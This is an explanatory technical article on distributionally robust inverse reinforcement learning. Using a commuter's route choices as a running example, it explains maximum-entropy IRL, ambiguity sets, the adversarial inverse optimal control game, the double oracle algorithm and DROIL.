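# Distributionally robust inverse reinforcement learning: planning for the worst demonstrator consistent with the data

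## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and hedging with a set of distributions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a type of machine learning that infers what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. A computer system, the learner, observes a demonstrator, usually a person, and infers a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number that is higher for what the demonstrator wants more. IRL and closely related problems are also called inverse optimal control or inverse optimisation. Distributionally robust IRL is a variant for cases where the data may be unreliable. The learner considers a set of possible descriptions of the demonstrator's behaviour that fit the data, rather than a single estimate, and picks the answer that does best if the worst of them is true.

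People use IRL because rewards are hard to write down. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even putting a peg in a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when the input is camera pixels, and that most real tasks need far more complex ones. Demonstrations are easier to collect. A car maker, for example, can learn from its customers' driving. But IRL typically assumes a single demonstrator who acts optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) notes that in many applications the data come from several people who fall short of the optimum by different amounts.

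To illustrate these difficulties, suppose a commuter can drive to work by road A (30 minutes), road B (40 minutes) or road C (35 minutes). The learner has a record of past mornings, which shows that the commuter took road A on 90% of them, road B on 10%, and never took road C. Researchers have also used route choice as a test case. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed the most widely used form of IRL on driving data that they called "inherently noisy and imperfect". For *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same four researchers trained a model on more than 100,000 miles driven by over 25 taxi drivers.

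### Rewards, policies and feature counts

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $I(s_0)$ over starting states, and a transition distribution $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$, also called the dynamics, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward function $r(s,a)$ (unknown in IRL), a horizon $T$ (the number of steps, possibly infinite), and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

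A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy in the MDP produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, with probability

$$p(\tau) = I(s_0)\prod_t \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The expected return of a policy is the average of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$ over the trajectories it produces, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

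Most of the theory assumes a reward that is linear in features, $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of measurable properties, such as minutes on the road or tolls paid, and $\theta$ is a list of unknown weights. The assumption is looser than it looks, because the features themselves can be complicated functions of the state. It also has a very convenient consequence. If

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

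denotes the policy's expected feature counts, then its return is simply $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Two policies with equal feature counts therefore earn equal returns, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built on this assumption of linearity: a learner that matches the demonstrator's feature counts does as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, without ever finding out what that standard is.

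The occupancy measure is more detailed than the feature counts. It records the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state: $u_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t\gamma^t\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,a_t=a\}]$. Summing the features weighted by these occupancies gives the feature counts. As Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) explain in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers the policy. Many algorithms search over occupancies because the return is linear in them, so finding the best policy becomes a linear program.

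The commuter makes a single decision each morning, so the occupancy measure is the share of mornings spent on each of the three roads, (0.9, 0.1, 0). With travel time as the only feature, the feature count is the average travel time, 31 minutes.

### Why the record does not settle the reward

*Principles of Robot Autonomy (2026)*, a robotics textbook, describes IRL as inherently ill-posed because infinitely many rewards could explain the same behaviour. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which gives every policy the same return and so makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an indifferent agent may happen to act just like one with real aims. Given this ambiguity, an early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement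 learning*, began by characterising all the rewards that make a given policy optimal.

A longer record does not remove the difficulty, because the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. However, for decision problems that include a bonus for randomising, they prove that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can recover it up to a constant.

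Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. Other differences between candidate rewards change the best policy, but Gleave and Toyer observe that they may do so only in states the demonstrator never visited. The commuter's record fits both a reward under which road C is slightly worse than A and one under which C is much worse. The learner will need to know which reward is right on a morning when A and B are both closed.

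When demonstrators behave noisily, degenerate rewards may be the only ones that make their behaviour optimal, as Chen, Monfort and colleagues note in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*. For example, if the commuter's reward is some weight times travel time, A and B can both be optimal only if 30 minutes and 40 minutes give the same reward, which requires a weight of zero.

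Maximum-entropy IRL gets out of this by dropping the demand for strict optimality. Among all distributions over trajectories whose feature counts match the demonstrations, it selects the one with the highest entropy, which is to say the most spread out. When the dynamics are deterministic, that distribution has the form

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\exp\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t\,\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

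where $Z_\theta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely, worse ones remain possible, and the model accounts for suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The learner adjusts $\theta$ until the feature counts agree. (For random dynamics a later version maximises causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices. Inserting random transitions into the formula above would model a demonstrator who seeks out risk.)

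For the commuter, with travel time as the only feature, the fit gives a reward of about −0.34 per minute. It predicts road A on 83% of mornings, road C on 15% and road B on less than 3%. The predicted average of 31 minutes matches the demonstrations, but C, which the commuter never took, is predicted more than five times as often as B, which they did take. This happens because the learner matched only travel time, and C is quicker than B. With a separate feature for each road, the prediction would have to match the observed 90% for A, 10% for B and 0% for C. In both cases, the learner produces a single distribution and treats it as correct.

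### Planning against a set of distributions

The alternative is to keep many distributions in play. Methods that do this share one template:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,Z)\big].$$

The learner chooses $x$, which may be a policy, a prediction or a vector of reward weights. $Z$ is whatever the learner is unsure about, such as the demonstrator's next action, and $\ell$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when the outcome is $Z$. For each $x$, the learner finds the distribution in the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ that makes the expected loss largest, then picks the $x$ for which this largest loss is smallest. The inner maximisation finds the worst case and is often described as an adversary's move, though no adversary need exist.

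The template comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They place it between two older approaches. Stochastic programming optimises against one distribution, and its solutions can be sensitive to errors in that distribution. Robust optimisation ignores probabilities and optimises against the worst single outcome, which can make it too cautious to be useful. The distributionally robust approach uses probabilities but does not assume they are known. The template reduces to stochastic programming if $\mathcal{Q}$ has only one member, and to robust optimisation if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution on the possible outcomes. Researchers in the field usually trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand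 are known.

Maximum-entropy IRL already fits the template, although its users do not always present it that way. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the learner minimizes its worst-case expected log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) by choosing the maximum-entropy distribution. Gleave and Toyer cite this result as a formal justification for the maximum-entropy principle. Later methods keep this game between learner and adversary but change the loss or the set of distributions the adversary can choose from.

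Every such method must specify what can vary, around what centre, and how far.

Much of the work on IRL lets the demonstrator's behaviour vary. Chen and colleagues allow any policy that reproduces the observed feature averages, because they think the policy's unknown parts should be treated "as pessimistically as possible". Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, reconstruct what a network of radars is optimising while letting the distribution of its noisy signals vary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) treats the distribution of observed decisions by someone balancing several objectives as uncertain.

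Other methods allow for uncertainty in the dynamics instead of the demonstrator's behaviour. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) keeps the expert's policy fixed while an adversary alters the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. For the commuter, uncertainty about behaviour means that the true shares of A, B and C may differ from the record, while uncertainty about dynamics means that the roads may not lead to the same delays as before. Brown and colleagues' paper belongs to another line of work, which hedges over the reward function.

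The centre of the set is normally an estimate, either the recorded frequencies of behaviour or a nominal transition law from data or a simulator. The radius, the largest distance from the centre that the set allows, reflects how wrong that estimate might be. The choice of radius matters because the guarantees of these methods depend on coverage, the event that the set contains the true distribution.

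### Moment sets, KL balls and Wasserstein balls

Three kinds of set are standard throughout this literature, and recent work such as *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still builds on them.

A moment set contains every distribution whose averages of certain quantities fall in a permitted range:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\{Q:\ \mathbb{E}_Q[f(Z)]\in\mathcal{F}\}.$$

In IRL, $f$ is the sum of features along a trajectory, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains either the observed average alone or all values within some tolerance of it. When the match is exact, there is no radius to adjust, and the set of distributions shrinks only if the learner adds features. Very different distributions can have the same averages, so moment sets always include some implausible distributions that ample data would rule out, as Kuhn and colleagues point out.

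A KL ball contains every distribution within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the centre $\hat P$. The divergence averages the logarithm of how much more probable each outcome is under $Q$ than under $\hat P$:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{Q:\ \sum_z Q(z)\log\frac{Q(z)}{\hat P(z)}\le r\Big\}.$$

If $\hat P$ gives an outcome zero probability and $Q$ does not, the divergence is infinite. So every distribution in the ball gives road C zero probability, however large the radius. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists this limitation among the known shortcomings of such sets.

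A Wasserstein ball measures distance by transport. Picture the two distributions as piles of sand, and let $d(z,\hat z)$ be the cost of carrying one unit of sand from $\hat z$ to $z$. The 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the least total cost of reshaping one pile into the other, and the ball is

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{Q:\ W_1(Q,\hat P)=\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,\hat Z)\sim\gamma}\big[d(Z,\hat Z)\big]\le r\Big\},$$

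where $\gamma$ ranges over the possible transport plans. A more general version raises the costs to a power $p$ and takes the $p$-th root of the total. Outcomes absent from the record are allowed, at a price that depends on how far they lie from the outcomes in it. The user has to decide what "far" means. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same construction for dynamics, with a separate ball of permitted transition laws around the nominal law for each state and action.

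A very simple learner shows how much the shape of the set matters. It predicts road A every morning and loses one point whenever the commuter takes another road, so its expected loss on the recorded trips is 0.1. Let the transport cost between two roads be the difference in their travel times. With the sizes in the table, each set raises the worst-case loss to 0.2, but the worst-case commuter is different for each set.

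| Ambiguity set | Road A | Road B | Road C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the record itself | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Moment set, average drive of 31 minutes | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| KL ball, radius 0.044 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Wasserstein ball, radius half a minute | 80% | 10% | 10% |

In the moment set, the worst-case demonstrator replaces B with a larger share of C, which keeps the average travel time unchanged. In the KL ball, the demonstrator can take A less often only by taking B more often. The Wasserstein ball allows shifts from A to either B or C, but shifting the same probability to C uses less of the ball's radius because C's travel time is closer to A's.

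### Four ways to misread the commuter

The learner might have too few days of data. If a commuter takes road C one morning in twenty, a twenty-day record will not include C more than a third of the time. This gap between a finite sample and the distribution behind it is called sampling error. Over 200 days, the chance that C never appears falls to about one in 28,000.

The B days might be slips. Perhaps the commuter always means to take A but misses the turn one morning in ten. Each slip is random, but the rate would still be one in ten after a decade of records, so it isn't caused by having too little data.

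Suppose a bypass has cut road C to 20 minutes, but the commuter still believes it takes 35. A learner with the correct times sees the commuter average 31 minutes, while someone choosing roads at random would average 30. Maximum-entropy IRL then assigns a positive reward to driving time, as if the commuter enjoyed long drives, even though the commuter only wants to get to work quickly.

The behaviour might also be a habit that works against the commuter's own aims. Suppose road A passes a bakery where the commuter keeps buying pastries despite having resolved to stop. A learner that infers a preference for road A describes the habit accurately but is wrong about the commuter's aims.

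Recording a full year of mornings would largely fix the shortage of days. It would not fix the slips, the bypass or the bakery, because these make what the commuter does differ from the intended behaviour, which is what the commuter would do if acting optimally for their true reward. That difference is systematic bias, and it does not shrink with more data. An ambiguity set over behaviour is centred on the recorded mornings, whatever produced them. Which of the four errors does planning for the worst member of that set guard against?

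## The game against the worst demonstrator who matches the observed averages

Adversarial inverse optimal control, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2016, uses a moment set with no tolerance. The learner uses only the average features of the recorded demonstrations and plans for the worst demonstrator who could have produced those averages.

The aim is imitation. The user supplies a loss function, which sets a penalty for the learner being in one state while the demonstrator is in another. For a robot this could be the distance between the two positions. For the commuter it could be one point for each wrongly predicted road. The learner chooses a policy $\hat\pi$, the adversary chooses a demonstrator policy $\check\pi$, and the learner solves

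$$\min_{\hat\pi}\ \max_{\check\pi\in\Xi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{loss}(\hat S_t,\check S_t)\Big],\qquad \Xi=\Big\{\check\pi:\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi(\check S_t)\Big]=\tilde c\,\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat S_t$ and $\check S_t$ are the learner's and the imagined demonstrator's states at step $t$, and $\tilde c$ is the average feature total in the demonstrations. Neither player's actions affect the other's state.

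In the commuter example, with travel time as the only feature, every demonstrator in $\Xi$ takes road A on between 80% and 90% of mornings. The learner gets the best worst case by predicting A every day. The worst demonstrator for that policy is the moment-set commuter from the earlier table, who takes A on 80% of mornings and C on 20%.

### How the matching constraint becomes a reward

The matching constraint is awkward to handle directly, because it ties together everything the adversary does over a whole trajectory. Chen and colleagues remove it in their Theorem 3 with Lagrange multipliers, a list $w$ containing one weight per feature. For a fixed learner's policy, consider

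$$\max_{\check\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{loss}(\hat S_t,\check S_t)+w\cdot\Big(\sum_t\phi(\check S_t)-\tilde c\Big)\Big].$$

If the adversary's averages match the record, the inner bracket averages zero and $w$ has no effect. If they don't match, some choice of $w$ drives the whole expression to minus infinity, so the adversary never picks such a policy. The constraint therefore still holds, although the adversary is now formally free to choose anything. Each player's policy can be written as a random mixture of deterministic policies (which always take the same action in the same situation), and the expected loss is linear in each player's mixture. That linearity allows the order of the minimum and maximum to change, and $w$ moves to the outside:

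$$\min_{w}\ \Big\{\min_{\hat\pi}\ \max_{\check\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{loss}(\hat S_t,\check S_t)+w\cdot\phi(\check S_t)\Big]-w\cdot\tilde c\Big\}.$$

For any given $w$, the inner part is an ordinary zero-sum game. At each step the adversary collects the learner's loss plus $w\cdot\phi$, so $w\cdot\phi$ works as a reward for the imagined demonstrator. After solving the game, the learner compares the adversary's average features with the recorded ones and updates the weights by

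$$w\leftarrow w-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\phi(\check S_t)\Big]-\tilde c\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a step size. If the worst-case commuter spends too long on the road, the weight on minutes falls and long drives become less attractive.

The commuter's weight settles at −0.2 per minute. If the learner always predicts A, the adversary earns −6 from taking A (30 minutes, correctly predicted), −6 from C (35 minutes, plus a point for the wrong prediction) and −7 from B. Any mix of A and C therefore earns the adversary the same −6, while choosing B lowers its payoff.

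In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang describe the final $w$ as the reward weights that rationalise the demonstrated behaviour. A user can use $w\cdot\phi$ as the reward in any standard planner. For the commuter, that planner picks A, or C if A is closed. But the size of the weights depends on the loss function. Setting the loss for a wrong prediction to two points would double the commuter's weight to −0.4, even though the commuter has not changed.

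### Consistency, and what "rich enough" requires

In Theorem 1, Chen and colleagues prove that their learner is Fisher consistent, meaning that it finds the best possible answer given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. If the features are rich enough that $\Xi$ contains only the demonstrator's real policy $\pi$, the learner minimises the true expected loss for any loss that adds up over states. The proof takes two lines: the adversary has to play $\pi$, so the game reduces to minimising the expected loss against $\pi$.

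The result adds little beyond that assumption. The averages must be exact, which takes unlimited demonstrations, and the features must rule out every demonstrator that would change the answer. Since the loss depends only on how often the demonstrator is in each state at each step, one yes-or-no feature for every pair of state and step is enough. That comes to roughly 1,300 features on a 9 by 9 grid with sixteen moves, whereas the grid experiments in the same paper use seven.

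Adding features also removes the pessimism. With a separate feature for each road, the set contains only the recorded commuter, so if a twenty-day record has no trips on C, the learner assigns C zero probability. Using few features preserves the hedge against a short record but gives up the consistency that many features provide. With many features, the learner converges on the demonstrator's actual policy, including the missed turns.

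Maximum margin planning, an older method and Chen and colleagues' main point of comparison, is not consistent even in this sense. It seeks a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more. Suppose the commuter takes A on 40% of mornings and B and C on 30% each, and the learner can give each road its own score. Raising A's score by a small amount $a$ lowers the penalty for falling short of the margin by $a$ on the 40% of mornings when the commuter takes A, but raises it by $a$ on the other 60%. The method therefore scores all three roads equally, no matter how many mornings are recorded, whereas the adversarial learner, with one feature per road, predicts A.

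### The double oracle algorithm

For each value of $w$, the learner has to solve a game whose moves are entire deterministic policies. There are up to $|A|^{|S|T}$ of them, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. Four actions, 81 cells and sixteen steps give about $10^{780}$, so nobody can write out the table of payoffs. The double oracle algorithm avoids doing so by starting with a few policies and adding others only as they prove useful:

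1. Solve the small game in which each player may use only the policies collected so far. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures that neither player can improve on alone.
2. Find the adversary's best reply to the learner's mixture among all possible policies, and add it to the adversary's collection if it improves the adversary's result.
3. Solve the enlarged game, find the learner's best reply in the same way, and add it if it helps.
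4. Repeat until neither player can improve.

Finding a best reply for the adversary is an ordinary planning problem. The adversary's reward for being in state $s$ at step $t$ is the average loss against the learner's mixture plus $w\cdot\phi(s)$. Value iteration, a standard planning method that works backwards from the last step, finds the best policy quickly.

For the commuter, take $w=-0.1$ and start both players on A. The adversary's best reply is C, which gains a point for the wrong prediction and loses half a point for five extra minutes. The learner's best reply to C is C. In the resulting two-by-two game, the learner predicts A three-quarters of the time and the adversary chooses A and C equally often. Adding B would help neither player, so the algorithm stops. The worst-case commuter averages 32.5 minutes, above 31, so the update lowers $w$ towards −0.2.

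McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the algorithm in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), where they planned routes for a robot past sensors that an opponent had hidden. They proved that it always finishes, because there are finitely many policies and every round before the last adds at least one. It took 14 to 47 rounds on their maps. In one case it finished in 18 seconds, while solving the problem directly took more than two hours, although a memory shortage accounted for part of the gap.

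A guarantee that the algorithm eventually finishes is weak when there are $10^{780}$ policies. Bashiri and colleagues point out that the equilibrium isn't guaranteed to use a small set of policies, so Chen and colleagues' learner may have to solve exponentially many planning problems. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that the algorithm can need exponentially many rounds in general. In the paper's simplest example, one player writes a string of $k$ bits and the other tries to guess it. The exact equilibrium uses all $2^k$ strings, and the algorithm has to add them one at a time. It gets within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, so a user who accepts a small error can stop early.

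Stopping early fails in another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, where the higher number wins and winning by exactly one doubles the payoff. The best reply is never more than one above the highest number collected so far, so the algorithm goes through an exponentially long list even though the equilibrium is a single number. Neither example is an imitation game, and Zhang and Sandholm note that tens or hundreds of rounds usually suffice in practice. But the imitation learner has to solve a new game after every update of $w$, so the rounds add up. Bashiri and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting the game as a convex optimisation of manageable size.

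### When the learner cannot do what the demonstrator does

Robots often learn from people or from better robots. Chen and colleagues call this difference in abilities a difference in embodiment, and illustrate it with a robot that has to imitate a slower one that can walk over barriers. A small change lets the game handle this difference: the adversary's policy runs under the demonstrator's dynamics $\tau$ and must match the recorded averages there, while the learner's policy runs under its own dynamics $\hat\tau$. Both sets of dynamics must be known. The learner then stays as close as it can to wherever the demonstrator might be.

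Whether that is sensible depends on the loss. Suppose the learner drives a van that is too tall for a bridge on road A, and still loses one point whenever it takes a different road from the commuter. The worst-case commuter can avoid B entirely or C entirely, so the learner's best policy is to hedge by taking B on two mornings in three and C on the rest, although C is faster. If the loss is instead the difference in minutes between the two roads, the learner takes C every morning.

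The van example also shows a problem with treating $w$ as a reward. Under the one-point loss, the weight on driving time is about +0.07 per minute, as if the commuter liked long drives. But the weight is a Lagrange multiplier, so it measures how the constraint affects the learner's loss. A longer recorded average would mean that the commuter used B or C more often, and the van would then have matched the commuter more often. So the weight is positive because of the van's limits. This particular distortion does not arise when the learner can do everything the demonstrator can.

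A more common approach is to learn the reward first and then plan for it under the new dynamics. A van that had learned the commuter's preference for short drives would choose C without a measure of distance between roads. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that doing the two steps separately is wasteful because errors in the learned reward carry over directly into the new plan. Solving both environments' equations together cancels that effect to first order, and tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory. Their analysis, unlike that of Chen and colleagues, assumes that the demonstrator's choices are random in the way maximum-entropy IRL describes.

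*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that a reward carries over only if the demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics, and has the learner choose which dynamics to request next. Direct imitation is still used as a baseline. For example, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes a comparison policy whose occupancy measure is as close as possible to the expert's under the new dynamics. That is similar to the van's problem, but it assumes the demonstrator's behaviour is known.

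### Matching, margins and loops

The methods that Chen and colleagues compare all agree in the easy case, where the feature averages of a single demonstrated trajectory are an extreme point of the achievable set. Some reward then makes that trajectory the unique optimum, and each method finds such a reward. The methods give different results when the demonstrations are suboptimal and their averages fall in the interior of the set.

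Abbeel and Ng's feature matching accepts any mixture of policies with the right averages. For the commuter, it accepts both 90% A with 10% B and 80% A with 20% C. In larger problems, the mixture may switch between extreme policies that are nothing like the demonstrator's. Chen and colleagues say such mixtures often imitate poorly. Maximum-entropy IRL spreads probability over every policy. The adversarial game mixes only policies that are competitive under the learned weights, which makes it similar to maximum margin planning. On the commuter's original record, with travel time as the only feature, maximum margin planning finds the same weight as the game, −0.2.

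Their objection to maximum-entropy IRL is that roads nobody uses can distort what it learns. Its path probabilities can add up to one only if the sum of $e^{-\mathrm{cost}}$ over all paths is finite. Suppose a junction on the way to work offers two ways round the block, both returning to the same junction at cost $C_1$. There are $2^i$ paths that go round $i$ times. If the direct route costs $C_0$, the sum is

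$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}2^i e^{-C_0-iC_1}=e^{-C_0}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}e^{\,i(\ln 2-C_1)},$$

which is finite only if $C_1>\ln 2\approx 0.69$. At the weight of −0.34 per minute that maximum-entropy IRL gave the commuter, each circuit has to take more than two minutes. With a quicker circuit on the map, the learner would have to make driving time more costly than the record suggests, even if the commuter had never once gone round the block. Chen and colleagues call this cycle sensitivity. Their own method has no such sum.

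Cycle sensitivity causes problems in practice. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports large spikes in the maximum-entropy loss when training on a road network with 200 million states, mostly when rewards came close to zero. The paper proves that the problem begins exactly when the network's dominant eigenvalue crosses 1. Careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules kept it under control. Maximum margin planning never has this problem, but it was less accurate. With the largest reward model, its best route exactly matched the driver's on 47% of test trips, compared with 50% for maximum-entropy IRL. Cycle sensitivity is a defect, but on this evidence it is a poor reason to give up on maximum-entropy IRL. The comparison did not include the adversarial method.

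### The grid and the basketball camera

Chen and colleagues first tested their method on simulated robots crossing a 9 by 9 grid to a target cell. A robot moved in its intended direction 70% of the time. The cost of entering a cell was a weighted sum of seven features plus a random amount that the features did not capture, and the demonstrator followed the optimal policy for that cost. The learner trained on 100 trajectories and was tested on another 100, where its loss was its average distance from the demonstrator's position.

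The adversarial learner had a lower loss than maximum margin planning on every grid size from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15, and at every level of noise in the costs and movements. It also had a lower loss when the two robots had different abilities. In one test, the demonstrator always moved as intended while the learner did so only 50% to 90% of the time. In another, the learner had to go around 20 to 60 obstacles that did not affect the demonstrator.

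The number of training trajectories made little difference to the loss, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of efficient learning. It also suggests that sampling error was a small part of the loss, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the method protects against errors from having few trajectories. The tests also didn't include a demonstrator who makes mistakes, since each one was optimal for its own costs. The grid tests compared the method only with maximum margin planning, not with maximum-entropy IRL.

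The demonstrator in the second study was a human expert who had filmed high school basketball games. The learner had to turn the camera left and right as the operator did, given the players' positions. Each state combined one of 61 camera angles with one of 5 turning speeds, for a total of 305 states. Half of the 46 recorded sequences were used for training and half for testing. At 60 frames per second and an average of 376 frames per sequence, the test set is roughly two and a half minutes of play.

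The adversarial learner followed the operator's angle more closely than three regression models did. Two of those models were jittery, and the third, which also used the previous camera angle, started well and then drifted away. Maximum margin planning did so badly that the authors left it off the charts of average loss. The method can therefore handle real human behaviour in a small problem where demonstrator and learner share the same camera. But the score measures distance from the operator's angle, so if the operator habitually swung too late on a fast break, a learner would score worse for swinging at the right moment.

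### Changing the set or giving up the worst case

Like *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a game, but the adversary chooses the worst-case dynamics instead of the worst-case demonstrator. Other researchers have recently kept the uncertain demonstrator but questioned the use of matched averages.

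In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe that recorded averages can mislead even when every recorded action is right. For example, a driving instructor may demonstrate the hardest junctions repeatedly, so the record contains far more of them than normal driving does. Their set therefore ignores how often each state appears and contains every policy that takes the recorded action in the recorded states. The learner solves a linear program to minimise its worst-case regret, the return it gives up compared with the expert, over those policies and all rewards of limited size. The basic set assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state. The commuter leaves the same house but takes A on some days and B on others, so no policy fits and the set is empty. An extended version allows for random choices within a tolerance.

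One of the 2016 paper's authors, Brian Ziebart, has since worked on a method without a worst-case demonstrator. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, argue that people often settle for behaviour that is good enough, and that matching their averages satisfies their standards only on average. Their learner tries to beat each demonstration on every cost feature at once. If it succeeds, the demonstrator should accept the result whatever the relative importance of the features, provided that less of each one is better. For a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ and a learner's trajectory $\xi$ with feature totals $f_k$, the training penalty is

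$$\sum_k\max\big\{\alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)+1,\ 0\big\},$$

which reaches zero once the learner is ahead by a margin of $1/\alpha_k$ on every feature.

When drives are compared by time, with a margin of a few minutes, a learner that takes road A beats the B mornings by more than the margin, so those missed turns don't influence it. If the bypass has cut the drive on C to 20 minutes, the same learner switches to C and beats every recorded morning. It can correct both errors because it is given the preference for shorter drives from the start, whereas the adversarial learner has to infer that preference from the commuter's behaviour.

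## How the choice of loss decides which demonstrator is worst

In the 2016 game, the user chooses the loss. In 2021, Bashiri and colleagues showed that maximum-entropy IRL is the same game with one particular loss, and they found a much smaller formulation of the game for many other losses. Their version, distributionally robust imitation learning (DROIL), uses the same moment set and allows any measure of the difference between two policies' behaviour.

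### Maximum-entropy IRL is already a worst-case method

Bashiri and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that when the DROIL game uses log loss, the learner's best strategy is the maximum-entropy distribution. They extend to DROIL a link between maximum entropy and worst-case log loss from earlier work. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004), on which they build, gives a short proof of this link for decisions in general.

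The maximum-entropy distribution with weights $w$ has log loss $\log Z-w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ on a trajectory $\tau$ with feature total $\phi(\tau)$, where $Z$ is the normalising constant. The learner's expected loss therefore depends on the demonstrator only through the average features, and it is the same for every demonstrator in the moment set because they all share those averages. No other prediction has a lower worst-case expected loss, because the maximum-entropy distribution is itself in the set, and no other prediction has a lower expected loss when the demonstrator follows that distribution.

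The maximum-entropy prediction for the commuter is 83% A, 15% C and just under 3% B. Its expected log loss is 0.54 whether the commuter behaves as recorded or takes A on 80% of mornings and C on the other 20%. A learner that copied the record would have a loss of 0.33 if the commuter behaved as recorded, but its loss would be infinite if the commuter ever took C.

Theorem 1 treats a policy as a distribution over whole trajectories. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that when the dynamics are random, the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories may not factor into the known dynamics and a policy, in which case no policy can produce it. The causal-entropy version avoids this problem, and *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) cites a proof that it also minimises the worst-case log loss.

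### Entropy for other losses

Grünwald and Dawid define an entropy for every loss $\ell$:

$$H(P)=\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\big[\ell(a,Z)\big].$$

This generalised entropy is the expected loss when the learner knows the distribution $P$ and makes the best choice $a$ against it. For log loss it is the ordinary entropy. For 0-1 loss, which is one for a wrong guess and zero for a right one, it is one minus the largest probability, since the best guess is the most probable outcome. For squared distance it is the variance, since the best guess is the mean.

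Whenever the game has an equilibrium, the worst-case demonstrator is the member of the set with the largest generalised entropy, a result that Bashiri and colleagues extend to imitation in their Proposition 1. This is the demonstrator who would be hardest to match even if the learner knew exactly how they behave. Changing the loss can change which demonstrator this is.

### Three positions

Suppose a demonstrator stands at position 0, 1 or 2, and the learner knows only that the average position is 1. The moment set then contains every distribution that gives positions 0 and 2 probability $q$ each and position 1 the remaining $1-2q$.

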